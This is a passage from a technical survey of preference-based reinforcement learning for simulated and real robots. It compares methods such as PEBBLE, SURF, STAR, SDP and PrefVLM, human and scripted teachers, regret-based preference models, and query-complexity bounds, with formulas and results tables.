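Another experiment replaced next-state prediction with a task about altered camera images, which teaches the network to recognise a state but not to predict what follows from an action. On the walker with 50 labels, the agent with this task scored 0.06, the same as PEBBLE, while the dynamics-aware agents scored 0.18 and 0.28. With 1,000 labels it reached 0.46, well above PEBBLE's 0.11 but below the dynamics-aware agents.

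The network can also overfit to the self-supervised task if the agent learns slowly or its observations hardly vary, because the buffer then fills with near-duplicates. For this reason, Metcalf and colleagues ran the self-supervised task only at every fifth reward model update on sweep into with camera images.

### Starting from earlier tasks

The labels don't all have to come from the current task. Most of the robot-arm tasks involve reaching for an object and moving it, so a reward model already trained on other tasks should need fewer labels for a new one. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* describes a method that pre-trains the reward model on ten earlier tasks, then adapts it to the new task as the teacher answers queries.

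Simply training one model on all ten tasks would produce a compromise. Opening a drawer requires pulling and closing it requires pushing, so a model that averages the two is of little use for either. The method instead looks for a starting point from which a few labels can move the model either way, using an algorithm called model-agnostic meta-learning. Write ψ for the model's weights and L(ψ, Dᵢ) for its loss on the comparisons from task i. Each pre-training update is

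ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σ L( ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ )

The expression inside the outer brackets gives the weights the model would have after one training step on task i, with step size α. The update then changes the starting weights, with step size β, to minimize the loss after that trial step across all the tasks.

On the new task, the model resets to its pre-trained weights after every feedback session and adapts again using all the labels collected so far. This prevents the first few labels from having a lasting effect on the weights. A version that started from the pre-trained weights but never reset to them usually did better than PEBBLE, though not as well as the full method.

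The researchers tested the method on six arm tasks that were not among the ten, with five runs per task and a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget for each. The method reached nearly 100% success on almost all six, and matched the reference agent's final performance on every task except button press. On three tasks, it did almost as well with half that many labels. Where PEBBLE's largest budget was 50,000 queries, a twentieth is still 2,500, which would take a person two to three and a half hours to answer.

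The pre-training involved hidden supervision, because a program generated its comparisons from the true rewards of the ten earlier tasks, and someone had already written those ten reward functions. The researchers note that the comparisons could instead come from people's labels or from policies already trained for the earlier tasks. For example, a program could rank a policy trained to open drawers above one trained to close windows when the task is opening drawers. Each source still requires someone to have taught the robot related tasks before. The researchers expect learning the reward from scratch to work better if the new task is too different from the earlier ones.

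The same researchers also had people train the agents. In many of the queries chosen by disagreement, the two behaviors looked identical to the users, who couldn't be expected to notice a slight difference in the angle of a joint. The researchers let users skip queries, chose more of the queries at random, and gave the agent more practice between sessions. Users then trained a robot arm to close a window and a door, and two simpler simulated robots to reach a goal that only the user knew.

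On the simpler tasks, the pre-trained reward model conveyed the goal better than PEBBLE's did. PEBBLE failed completely on window close. Users also found queries about the arm tasks easier to answer with pre-training, probably because the arm soon began handling objects and its attempts were easier to tell apart. Prior knowledge was a disadvantage in closing the door, because the pre-trained model favoured taking hold of the handle first, although an arm can close the door by slamming into it. PEBBLE made some progress on this task.

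The method also worked on a real robot arm, although the policies were trained in simulation and then transferred. The arm had to reach two goals and push a block to two others. In all four cases, the method came closer to the goal than PEBBLE did, with average errors of 6 to 19 centimetres compared with PEBBLE's 10 to 28.

### Treating random behaviour as worthless

Most robots don't have ten earlier tasks to learn from, but any robot can collect data by moving at random. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) collect 50,000 steps from a random policy and label every step with the lowest reward the environment can give. Before the teacher answers any queries, their method, SDP, trains the reward model to predict this value for these steps with a squared-error loss.

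SDP then puts the same steps in the agent's replay buffer and trains the agent briefly so that its behaviour changes. It draws the teacher's queries only from this new behaviour, so the teacher doesn't have to use the first queries to establish that twitching on the floor is bad.

Most of the labels are slightly wrong, because even a random policy sometimes earns a little reward. Muslimani and Taylor argue that this bias is small if the data really are poor, and that the extra data make the model's estimates less erratic. They added SDP to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and MRN on nine tasks, with five runs each. SDP significantly improved either final performance or the area under the learning curve in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and was never significantly worse. Counting an improvement on either measure makes false positives more likely, but chance alone would produce only about two in 36. They also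 report success with human teachers in a 16-person study.

SDP needs no earlier labels, but it assumes that the reward's minimum is known and that all random behaviour is about equally bad. The first assumption is less important. The benchmark's designers chose the minimum, but comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so a designer could pick any number. The second matters more because some random steps are better than others. If the arm nudges the puck towards the hole, SDP gives that step the same label as one in which the arm touches nothing, and later training has to correct this. The random steps also take time on a physical robot. At twenty actions a second, 50,000 steps take about 42 minutes, five times as long as PEBBLE's exploration phase.

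### Limiting the reward gap and the value estimate

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits what the reward model and the policy can learn from the existing data, with a separate restriction on each, instead of adding more data.

For the reward model, they soften the teacher's answers. If the teacher prefers A, the label for A becomes 1 − ε instead of 1, and the label for B becomes ε instead of 0. Write P for the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A. The loss for the pair is then

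loss = −(1 − ε) log P − ε log(1 − P)

As before, P depends only on the reward gap Δ, through P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is

slope = P − (1 − ε)

Training stops changing the gap when the slope is zero, that is, when P = 1 − ε. Since P / (1 − P) = exp Δ, the best gap is

Δ = log( (1 − ε) / ε )

If ε is 0.1, the best gap is log 9, or about 2.2. Bai and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments, which gives log 19, or about 2.9. When the gap is larger than the best gap, the slope is positive, so training reduces it. With ordinary labels, ε is zero and the best gap is infinite.

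Christiano and colleagues' assumption that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time looks similar, but it limits only the predicted probability of any answer, to 0.95. It doesn't limit the gap in predicted reward, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Softened labels don't identify which feature the teacher cared about. A model that rewards bent knees will still reward them, but less, so the critic will accumulate a smaller error. Softened labels also work poorly with SURF. With ε at 0.05, the model learns to predict the teacher's answers with a probability of about 0.95, so few of its predictions on similar pairs would reach SURF's threshold of 0.99.

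STAR's other restriction concerns actions the agent hasn't tried. The ordinary critic's target can use any action that the policy proposes, including one whose high value is pure extrapolation. STAR trains a second, conservative critic, whose targets use only states and actions from the replay buffer. It combines their values with the formula

combined value = β log( average of exp(Q / β) )

where Q is the conservative critic's value for a recorded action. The result lies between the average and the maximum of the recorded values. A large β brings it close to the average, and a small β brings it close to the maximum. Suppose the buffer contains two actions with values of 4 and 6, and β is 1. The combined value is 5.4. If the ordinary critic estimates 9 for an action that the agent has never taken, that number doesn't enter the calculation.

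The conservative critic influences the agent's actions through a reference policy, which takes actions with higher conservative values more often. STAR penalises the agent's policy for departing from this reference policy. The agent can still try something new, but only if the ordinary critic's estimate is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

Bai and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions, an estimate that uses only recorded actions never exceeds the ordinary one once both have converged, and that the two are equal if the agent has tried every action in every state. But both estimates use the learned reward. If the reward model overrates bending the knee, and the agent has often done it, the conservative critic will overrate it too, which is why STAR needs both restrictions.

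The STAR experiments covered six online tasks, with five runs each. The query budget was 100 for the running cheetah, button press and window open, 200 for the walker, 1,000 for the quadruped and 4,000 for sweep into. All methods used PEBBLE's exploration phase and chose queries by disagreement. Scores are fractions of the reference agent's performance.

| Method | Three locomotion tasks | Three arm tasks | Average |
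|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

STAR's average of 0.941 is 35% higher than the 0.698 of MRN, the next best method. Most of the lead comes from the arm tasks, where STAR leads MRN by 0.386, compared with 0.100 on the locomotion tasks.

Bai and colleagues then removed each restriction in turn. The table gives returns for the cheetah and success rates for the arm.

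| Task | STAR | Without softened labels | Without conservative critic | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 714 | 609 | 580 | 492 |
| Window open | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweep into | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

Both restrictions helped on all three tasks, and the conservative critic helped somewhat more. The success rates are hard to reconcile with STAR's average score of 1.000 on the arm tasks, which means it matched the reference agent. STAR opened the window only 65% of the time, so the reference agent may also have failed often, or these tests may have used different settings.

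On the running cheetah, Bai and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the discounted true reward the policy then earned. The critic overestimated by 32% with SURF, 25% with MRN and 7% with STAR. This ranking supports their explanation, but the percentages mean little because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

### What still helps when labels are plentiful

On the easier robots, learning how the robot moves helps mainly when labels are scarce. In tests by Metcalf and colleagues, the better dynamics-aware agent led PEBBLE on the walker by 0.45 with 50 labels, 0.16 with 500 and 0.05 with 1,000. On the cheetah, the lead fell from 0.35 with 50 labels to 0.08 with 500. On the quadruped, it was still 0.36 with 2,000 labels, so a number of labels that is ample for one robot may be small for another.

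SURF's advantage also shrinks on the walker as the number of labels grows. Park and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries and found the largest gains with 50 and 100. Metcalf and colleagues likewise found that SURF led PEBBLE by 0.26 at 50 labels and by 0.04 at 500. On the cheetah, SURF went from 0.20 ahead of PEBBLE to 0.30 behind. This may be because pseudo-labels add more of the model's own errors than useful information once the teacher's labels are good enough to train a policy. But SURF's lead on the quadruped grew with the budget, so this can't be a general rule.

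Pre-training on earlier tasks reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't improve final performance, since PEBBLE did about as well with its original label budget. SDP's information should also become less useful as training goes on, because it describes random behaviour and competent agents rarely act randomly. The 36 comparisons can't confirm this because each task had only one label budget.

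STAR has the best evidence of helping across label budgets, but that evidence is narrow. It outperformed PEBBLE, SURF and MRN on the walker with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labels. Tasks with 100 labels did better with more softening (a larger ε), and those with 1,000 or 4,000 did better with less, as one would expect if softening mainly compensates for scarce labels. The conservative critic may remain useful as labels increase, because critics overestimate untried actions even when the reward is correct. Removing it lowered performance by 30 percentage points on the Sweep Into task with 4,000 labels, though that is still few compared with the 25,000 or more used in PEBBLE's experiments on the same task.

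## Human labels, scripted labels and the true reward compared

Almost every result so far comes from experiments where a scripted teacher replaces the person and a reference agent trained on the true reward sets the level that a preference-trained agent should reach. If an agent learns less from a person's label than from a script's, the reported query counts understate how many queries a person would have to answer. And if an agent can learn faster from comparisons than from the true reward, the reference agent isn't the upper limit that researchers often assume.

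### How much a person's label is worth

Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted labels most directly. On eight simulated robot tasks, they trained one agent on 700 human labels and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones.

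These exchange rates are rough because every human curve shows a single run, while the scripted curves average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. One lucky or unlucky run could change the estimate a lot, especially since training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one. For the cheetah and a reaching arm, one of the researchers, rather than a contractor, gave the labels.

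Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels did worse on Atari. People make mistakes, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and contractors worked at an uneven pace. The uneven pace matters because if a contractor answers 500 queries in one sitting and then stops for the day, most of the labels cover the narrow range of behaviour the agent showed during that sitting. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds were confusing to watch.

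The contractors judged short videos by written instructions rather than by their own tastes, so the experiment tested how well people could apply a given rule. For the hopper, the instructions put movement to the right first and used height to break ties. The original robot tasks penalised large forces in the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the true reward because viewers couldn't have seen the forces. If they had kept it, the scripted teacher would have had information that people lacked.

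PEBBLE's human trials used far fewer labels. Lee and colleagues acted as the trainers themselves, watched one-second clips, and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, a quadruped to wave a front leg with 200, and a hopper to do a backflip with 50, compared with about 900 for the backflip in 2017. But these behaviours have no true reward to score them by, and Lee and colleagues didn't train matching agents with a scripted teacher, so the trials can't show how useful a human label is compared with a scripted one. The trainers also knew exactly how their method worked, which most users would not.

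### Scripted teachers with human failings

Since human trials are slow and hard to repeat, Lee and colleagues gave the scripted teachers in *B-Pref* some human failings. The program answers each query in four stages:

1. If neither clip's true reward adds up to a minimum, it skips the query.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a clip at random, with a higher probability for the clip with more reward.
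4. With probability ε, it reverses that choice.

The probability in the third stage is

P(A over B) = exp(β·S(A)) / (exp(β·S(A)) + exp(β·S(B)))

where S(A) is a weighted sum of the true rewards in clip A. A reward k steps before the end of the clip has weight γ^k. The constant β controls how consistently the teacher picks the better clip: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the teacher stops making errors. Each of the six standard teachers either has no failing or has exactly one.

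| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞ | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Often errs on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, however clear the pair |
| Skipping | Minimum total above 0 | Refuses to compare two poor clips |
| Indifferent | Tie margin above 0 | Declares a tie when the clips are close |
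| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the clip |

The thresholds for the skipping and indifferent teachers rise as the agent improves. Both are a tenth of the agent's current average return per clip. When a quadruped has a return of 400 over 1,000 steps, it earns an average of 20 in a 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2. When the return reaches 800, the threshold is 4. The short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip, so a robot that walks well and then stumbles at the end will usually lose the comparison.

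The stochastic teacher is least reliable early in training. With clip totals of 30 and 20, it almost never errs. But a quadruped that can barely move may earn 2 in one clip and 1 in another, and the teacher then picks the better clip only 73% of the time. The mistaken teacher errs at the same rate throughout. Even on the most informative query, a 10% error rate reduces the information in an answer from 1 bit to

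1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

so an agent would need nearly twice as many of these labels to receive the same information.

Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and Preference PPO with each teacher, using ten runs per setting. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and indifferent teachers, whose answers are never wrong, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Lee and colleagues also softened the mistaken teacher's labels by the same amount as STAR does, but this barely helped the walker. Softening makes the reward model less confident about every answer without identifying which ones are wrong.

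On the quadruped, the skipping and indifferent teachers produced better agents than the oracle did. This is surprising, particularly for the skipping teacher, because skipped queries still count toward the session's total in the benchmark's pseudocode, so the agent did better with fewer labels. Lee and colleagues report the result without explaining it.

A plausible explanation for the indifferent teacher's result is that it can label two clips as about equal, while the oracle can only rank them. Suppose two clips earn 20.0 and 20.1. The oracle has to pick the second, so the reward model keeps widening the predicted gap and may give a large reward to some trivial difference in how the robot holds a leg. If the clips are labeled a tie, the loss is lowest when their predicted totals are equal. Christiano and colleagues likewise considered ties informative, as long as there weren't too many.

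The skipping teacher removes a similar source of error. If both clips show a quadruped on its back, the oracle still chooses one, and the reward model learns to favour a particular way of lying there. People seem to want the option to skip too, since users in the few-shot trials skipped queries when the clips looked identical. All the agents in this comparison chose queries by disagreement, which selects many near-ties and so makes both explanations more likely. The quadruped is also the harder of the two walking robots to control, so it probably spends longer producing pairs of equally bad clips.

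Each of these teachers has only one failing. A person may be short-sighted, inconsistent and occasionally careless in the same session, and Lee and colleagues point out that researchers can combine the settings to imitate such a person.

### Agents that overtake the reference agent

An agent trained on the true reward may not always learn fastest, even though that reward contains all the information available to the scripted teacher. Lee and colleagues call this reference agent an upper bound in their work on PEBBLE. No agent can earn a higher true return than the best possible policy, but a reference agent partway through training hasn't found that policy and may never find it. Another agent with the same algorithm and a more helpful reward can therefore be ahead of it at any point.

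More detailed feedback doesn't always help. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact true total reward instead of the teacher's choices. On the robot tasks, learning from choices worked much better. They suggest that the size of the rewards varies too much for a network to predict easily, while predicting choices requires it to get only the relative values right. On Atari, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

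Several preference-trained agents have outperformed their reference agents. With 1,400 scripted labels, the 2017 agents did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on human labels did clearly better than those trained on scripted labels on Ant, a four-legged robot, and better than the reference agent on the driving game Enduro. Hu and colleagues report that QPA, which collects labels on recent behaviour, was ahead of its reference agent early in training on both quadruped tasks. On the walking quadruped, the scores of RUNE, MRN and the dynamics-aware agents relative to a reference agent also averaged above 1 over the whole run.

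The usual explanation is reward shaping, which means rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose an agent stands five steps from a goal and can step forwards or backwards. The true reward is 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. If the agent moves at random, it has a 1 in 32 chance of walking straight to the goal. Until it arrives, it can't tell from the reward which steps were good.

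Suppose a teacher prefers a clip of three forward steps that ends at the goal to a clip that ends somewhere else. A reward model can fit this label by giving 1 to the last step or, equally well, ⅓ to each of the three steps, since the total is the same. If the model then extends the ⅓ reward to all forward steps, an agent five steps from the goal earns ⅓ for its first step toward it. The learned reward can therefore be easier to follow, although the ambiguity makes the true reward harder to recover.

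Shaping can also go wrong if backward steps earn 0, because the agent can then collect ⅓ again and again by stepping back and forth without ever reaching the goal. If backward steps earn −⅓ instead, the gains and losses from pacing cancel, and walking to the goal is still the best plan. A reward model trained on a few clips might learn either version.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that shaping may explain their result with 1,400 labels, because the reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward. In Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the human labellers favoured clips in which it came closer to doing so. The agent with human labels beat the reference agent partly because the reference agent's algorithm explored this game poorly. A different algorithm, DQN, scored about as well on the true reward as the agent with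 human labels.

On Ant, contractors were instructed to prefer the clip in which the robot stood upright, and to consider speed only if that didn't decide between the clips. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Human labels may therefore have done better because the contractors followed a well-chosen rule, and a script that followed the same rule might have matched them.

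### Explanations other than shaping

The preference-trained robots differed from their reference agents in exploration as well as reward. Christiano and colleagues gave them a bonus for keeping the policy varied, because the usual algorithm explored too little when the learned reward kept changing. The extra exploration could explain the robots' slight lead with 1,400 labels, but so could chance, since each curve averages only five runs.

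Hu and colleagues suggest that QPA's learned reward may include information about what will happen later, which is a form of shaping. But QPA's hybrid replay, which favours recent experience, slightly improved PEBBLE on some tasks by itself, so it might have helped the reference agent too.

Hybrid replay can't explain every case, because RUNE and MRN overtook a reference agent on the quadruped without it. But those methods started with PEBBLE's exploration phase, which may have given them an advantage over an agent that started from a random policy. *B-Pref* avoided this problem by giving the reference agents the same exploration phase. A cleaner test of shaping would train two identical agents from scratch, one on a finished reward model and the other on the true reward, so that any difference in speed would come from the reward.

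QPA's lead also depended on continuing feedback. On the quadruped tasks, it used 100 queries every 30,000 steps, so its 1,000 queries ran out after about 300,000 steps. Its progress then stalled, and the reference agent passed it. One would expect this from a reward model trained mainly on the agent's recent behaviour. Such a model may work very well for improving a slow walk, but its rewards become unreliable once the agent moves in ways that no label has covered, while the true reward remains correct.

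When Hu and colleagues increased the number of queries and spread them throughout training, QPA often learned faster than the reference agent, and on the running quadruped it also reached higher returns. They made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The true reward may also be a poor measure of what people want. When Lee and colleagues trained the walker on the benchmark's reward, it earned top scores by walking on one leg. With 200 human queries, they taught it to use both legs. If walking on both legs had scored lower on the true reward, a learning curve would have shown the improvement as a failure. The same problem applies to any score that divides by the reference agent's return.

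### What people compare

Shaping from human labels may come from how people judge clips. The standard reward model assumes that people choose the clip with more reward, but they may also consider where each clip starts and ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when its clip ends. The other escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses reward during its clip, yet most people would say it drove better.

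Knox and colleagues propose that people choose the clip with less regret, meaning the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. Write V(s) for the highest return obtainable from state s onwards, and R for the total reward during the clip. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − [ R + V(end) ]

and the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp( regret(A) − regret(B) ))

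For example, suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination, so V is minus the distance left. Both clips start five steps away. In clip A, the van moves two steps closer, and the clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In clip B, it moves two steps further away, and the clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.98. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts 0.5.

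When actions have uncertain results, Knox and colleagues compare each action's average result with that of the best action, so a good decision with an unlucky outcome has no regret. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning W or losing 10, and declining it earns 0. The gamble is worth taking if W is 11 but not if it is 9. A teacher who always picks the outcome with more reward ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, so no number of these error-free answers can show whether to gamble. If the teacher errs more often on close pairs, the frequency of the errors shows how far apart the outcomes are. Answers based on regret show whether to gamble even when the teacher makes no errors.

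More generally, Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always determine which policies are best, but answers based on summed reward sometimes don't. Adding 2 to every reward in the van example turns −1 per step into +1. The summed-reward model's predictions for clips of equal length stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the destination forever. This problem doesn't arise in the Control Suite tasks, because their episodes all last 1,000 steps, and Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks.

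Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 labels from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these labels better than the summed-reward model did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

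Knox and colleagues then divided the labels into equal sets and learned a reward from each one. With sets of about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The regret model therefore made better use of small sets of labels. The comparison somewhat favoured summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels specifically to help it. Without that batch, summed reward produced policies worse than random behaviour.

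Scripted labels gave a similar result. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random delivery grids and trained each model on labels generated by that same model. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every number of labels tested. An answer based on regret can therefore carry more information than one from the usual scripted teacher.

It is unclear how much of this saving would carry over to a robot. The grid was small enough for a program to calculate the best policy for any reward, so these results don't involve an agent learning by trial and error. The regret model also needs an estimate of V for every reward it considers, which Knox and colleagues obtained from a collection of policies prepared in advance. Preparing such a collection would be much harder for a quadruped.

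If people judge clips by regret, this might still help an agent whose reward model assumes they judge by summed reward. The two formulas for the probability are the same if the model's reward for each step is minus that step's regret. The model can then fit people's answers by giving the best action in every state a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward. An agent could maximize such a reward by looking only one step ahead. This could help explain why agents sometimes learn faster from human labels than from the true reward, but it can't explain the same effect with scripted labels, which don't depend on what happens after the clip.

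### Teaching the teachers

Instructions can change the criterion people use to judge clips. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This pushes people towards judging by summed reward rather than regret.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested deliberate influence of this kind, again with a delivery game. In one experiment, they showed either the summed reward or the regret beside each clip, without telling participants to use it. About 40 people in each group labelled 35 to 50 pairs. Both displays made people's answers more consistent with the quantity shown, and rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often at almost every number of labels. In practice nobody could show these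 quantities, because calculating them requires the reward that is supposed to be learned from the labels.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained two groups of ten people, one to work out regret for themselves and the other to work out summed reward. Training made each group's answers fit the matching preference model better. Agents reached near-optimal behaviour more often after the regret training, but the summed-reward training led to comparatively poor results. Labels that fit the reward model's assumption more closely are therefore not always more useful to the agent.

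The training in regret also failed to transfer to a different game. Participants trained in summed reward in the delivery game still applied it when they labelled clips from the other game, but those trained in regret answered much like untrained people. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the task was too tiring. A third approach, rewording the question put to participants, had significant effects only for some combinations of model and setting.

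### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model, which relates images to text, could answer queries without the fatigue that affects human labelers. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used one called LIV to compare clips of a robot arm. LIV converts each image and a description of the task, such as opening a door, into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The clip with the higher total similarity is labeled as preferred.

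On five robot-arm tasks, with five runs each, training on LIV's labels alone did not produce a competent agent, and neither did using the similarity directly as a reward. Even on a recording of an expert opening a door, the similarity fluctuated erratically instead of rising steadily as the door opened.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, PrefVLM, therefore uses labels from both LIV and a person. LIV labels every pair, and PrefVLM compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. It keeps labels that roughly agree with the prediction and reverses those that strongly disagree. It sends some of the uncertain pairs in between to the person. This filter, adapted from RIME, didn't help when LIV was the only source of labels, probably because a reward model trained on bad labels can't detect other bad labels.

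The person's answers also improve LIV. PrefVLM leaves the original network unchanged and trains two small layers on top of it, using both these answers and a prediction task that needs no teacher, in which the layers learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without the prediction task, success rates rose at first and then fell. Ghosh and colleagues say they fell because the agent improved, while the early answers covered only clumsy behaviour and LIV had learned too little about how the arm moves to evaluate anything better.

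PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. It needed only 500 to do so when LIV had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a window before learning to open one. To use fewer human labels, PrefVLM relies on LIV, which labels at least twenty pairs for every one sent to a person, so 1,000 human labels come with at least 20,000 from LIV.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the remaining labels as human feedback, but a script may well have supplied them. Training PrefVLM with 1,000 labels and PEBBLE with 1,000 and 2,000, on five tasks with five runs each, takes 100,000 labels, or 83 to 139 hours of work at the contractors' speed in 2017. If a script supplied the labels, the experiment shows that LIV can replace half of a faultless teacher's labels, and the reduction with real people could be larger or smaller. LIV dates from 2023, and vision-language models have improved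 a lot since then, so its failure as the only source of labels is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

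## How the number of queries limits performance

Whether a person, a script or a vision-language model does the labelling, an answer that picks one of two clips carries at most one bit. This sets a minimum that no method can avoid. Suppose the teacher's reward function is one of 1,000 candidates. At best, each answer rules out half of those that remain, so n error-free answers can single out one of at most 2ⁿ candidates. Nine answers are enough for 512 candidates and ten for 1,024:

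n ≥ log₂ 1,000 = 9.97, so at least 10 answers

If the teacher gets 10% of the answers wrong, each one carries at most 0.53 bits, as with the mistaken teacher in *B-Pref*, and the minimum nearly doubles:

n ≥ 9.97 / 0.53 = 18.8, so about 19 answers

Simple ways of handling errors take far more than 19 answers. If a program asks each of ten questions three times and takes the majority answer, it uses 30 answers and has a 75% chance of getting all ten right. Asking five times uses 50 answers and raises the chance to 92%. Both percentages assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful if a person misreads the same clip the same way each time.

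The minimum also assumes that some pair of clips always splits the remaining candidates in half. An agent that can only fall over can't produce a fast walk and a slow one for the teacher to compare, so early answers may give much less than one bit of information about walking. But the agent doesn't need to identify the exact reward function. If the 1,000 candidates lead to only eight different best policies, three well-chosen answers could be enough to find the right one.

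Most reward functions come from a large set of possibilities. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, and each weight can take 100 values. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, or 66.4 bits, so identifying the right one takes at least 67 error-free answers. If teachers never made mistakes, doubling the precision of all ten weights would add only ten more answers to this minimum.

### Why halving the error takes four times as many labels

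People make more mistakes when two clips are nearly equal, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes this too. Under the model, the teacher picks clip A over clip B with probability 0.60 if A's total reward is 0.4 higher, and 0.55 if it is 0.2 higher.

If a program asks n times about clips like these, the share of answers that favour A has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. When the true probability of an answer favouring A is 0.60, the program needs about 100 answers for that probability to be two standard deviations from an even split. When it is 0.55, the program needs about 400. Detecting a difference in reward half as large therefore takes four times as many answers.

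The scripted teacher in most experiments makes no errors. It ranks two clips that differ by 0.2 as reliably as two that differ by 20, so a reward model trained on its labels could improve faster than the square-root rule predicts.

### What the bounds measure

Theorists study how many queries an algorithm needs to reach a given goal, which they call its query complexity. The answer depends on the goal. One common goal is low regret, which is the total return the agent loses while it learns. (Knox and colleagues use the word differently, for the shortfall of a single clip.) In each round, the agent runs two policies, π and π′, and the teacher may compare the resulting trajectories. If V* is the best possible return, then

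regret after T rounds = Σ [ (V* − V(π)) + (V* − V(π′)) ]

For example, if the best return is 800 and the two policies earn 500 and 600, the round adds 300 + 200 = 500 to the regret.

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the policy in the last round could still be poor. The other common goal, best-policy identification, requires only that the policy the algorithm outputs at the end has, with high probability, a return within some margin ε of the best, regardless of how the agent performs during learning.

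### Three ways to save queries

*B-Pref* and most other experiments query the teacher on a fixed schedule. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, by Runzhe Wu and Wen Sun, instead describes an algorithm that queries the teacher only when the answer is uncertain. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over reward models and draws pairs of models from it. Each model in a pair predicts how much more reward one trajectory earned than the other. The algorithm queries the teacher if the two predictions differ, on average across pairs, by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 1, predictions of 3 and 2.5 would not lead to a query, but predictions of 3 and −1 would.

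A lower threshold means more queries and less regret. Wu and Sun set it to T^(−β), where β is between 0 and ½. Leaving out everything except the number of rounds T, they prove that

regret ≤ T^(1−β) and queries ≤ T^(2β)

Over a million rounds, β = ½ gives a regret of about 1,000 but allows a query in every round. With β = ¼, the algorithm makes about 1,000 queries and its regret is about 32,000. The average loss per round is T^(−β), which is one over the square root of the number of queries, so here too, halving the loss takes four times as many queries. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues which shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in every case.

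These guarantees require that both the reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in a set of features that the algorithm knows in advance. The full bound on queries grows with the fourth power of the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies it by at least 16. Wu and Sun say this dependence on the number of features may be looser than necessary. They also extend the approach to some nonlinear models, where the guarantee is about average regret over the possible tasks.

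The algorithm compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. Wu and Sun recommend this over comparing two trajectories from the same policy, because those become more alike as the policy converges.

In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) collect all the agent's experience before asking the teacher any questions. Their algorithm first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then looks for pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in ways that the pairs chosen so far don't cover, and runs each pair once. The teacher then compares the trajectories in a single batch, and the algorithm fits a reward to the answers and computes a policy from it.

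Write d for the number of features, S for the number of states and A for the number of actions. Leaving out constants and some other factors, the algorithm needs

labels: κ²d² / ε²

trajectory pairs: (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε²

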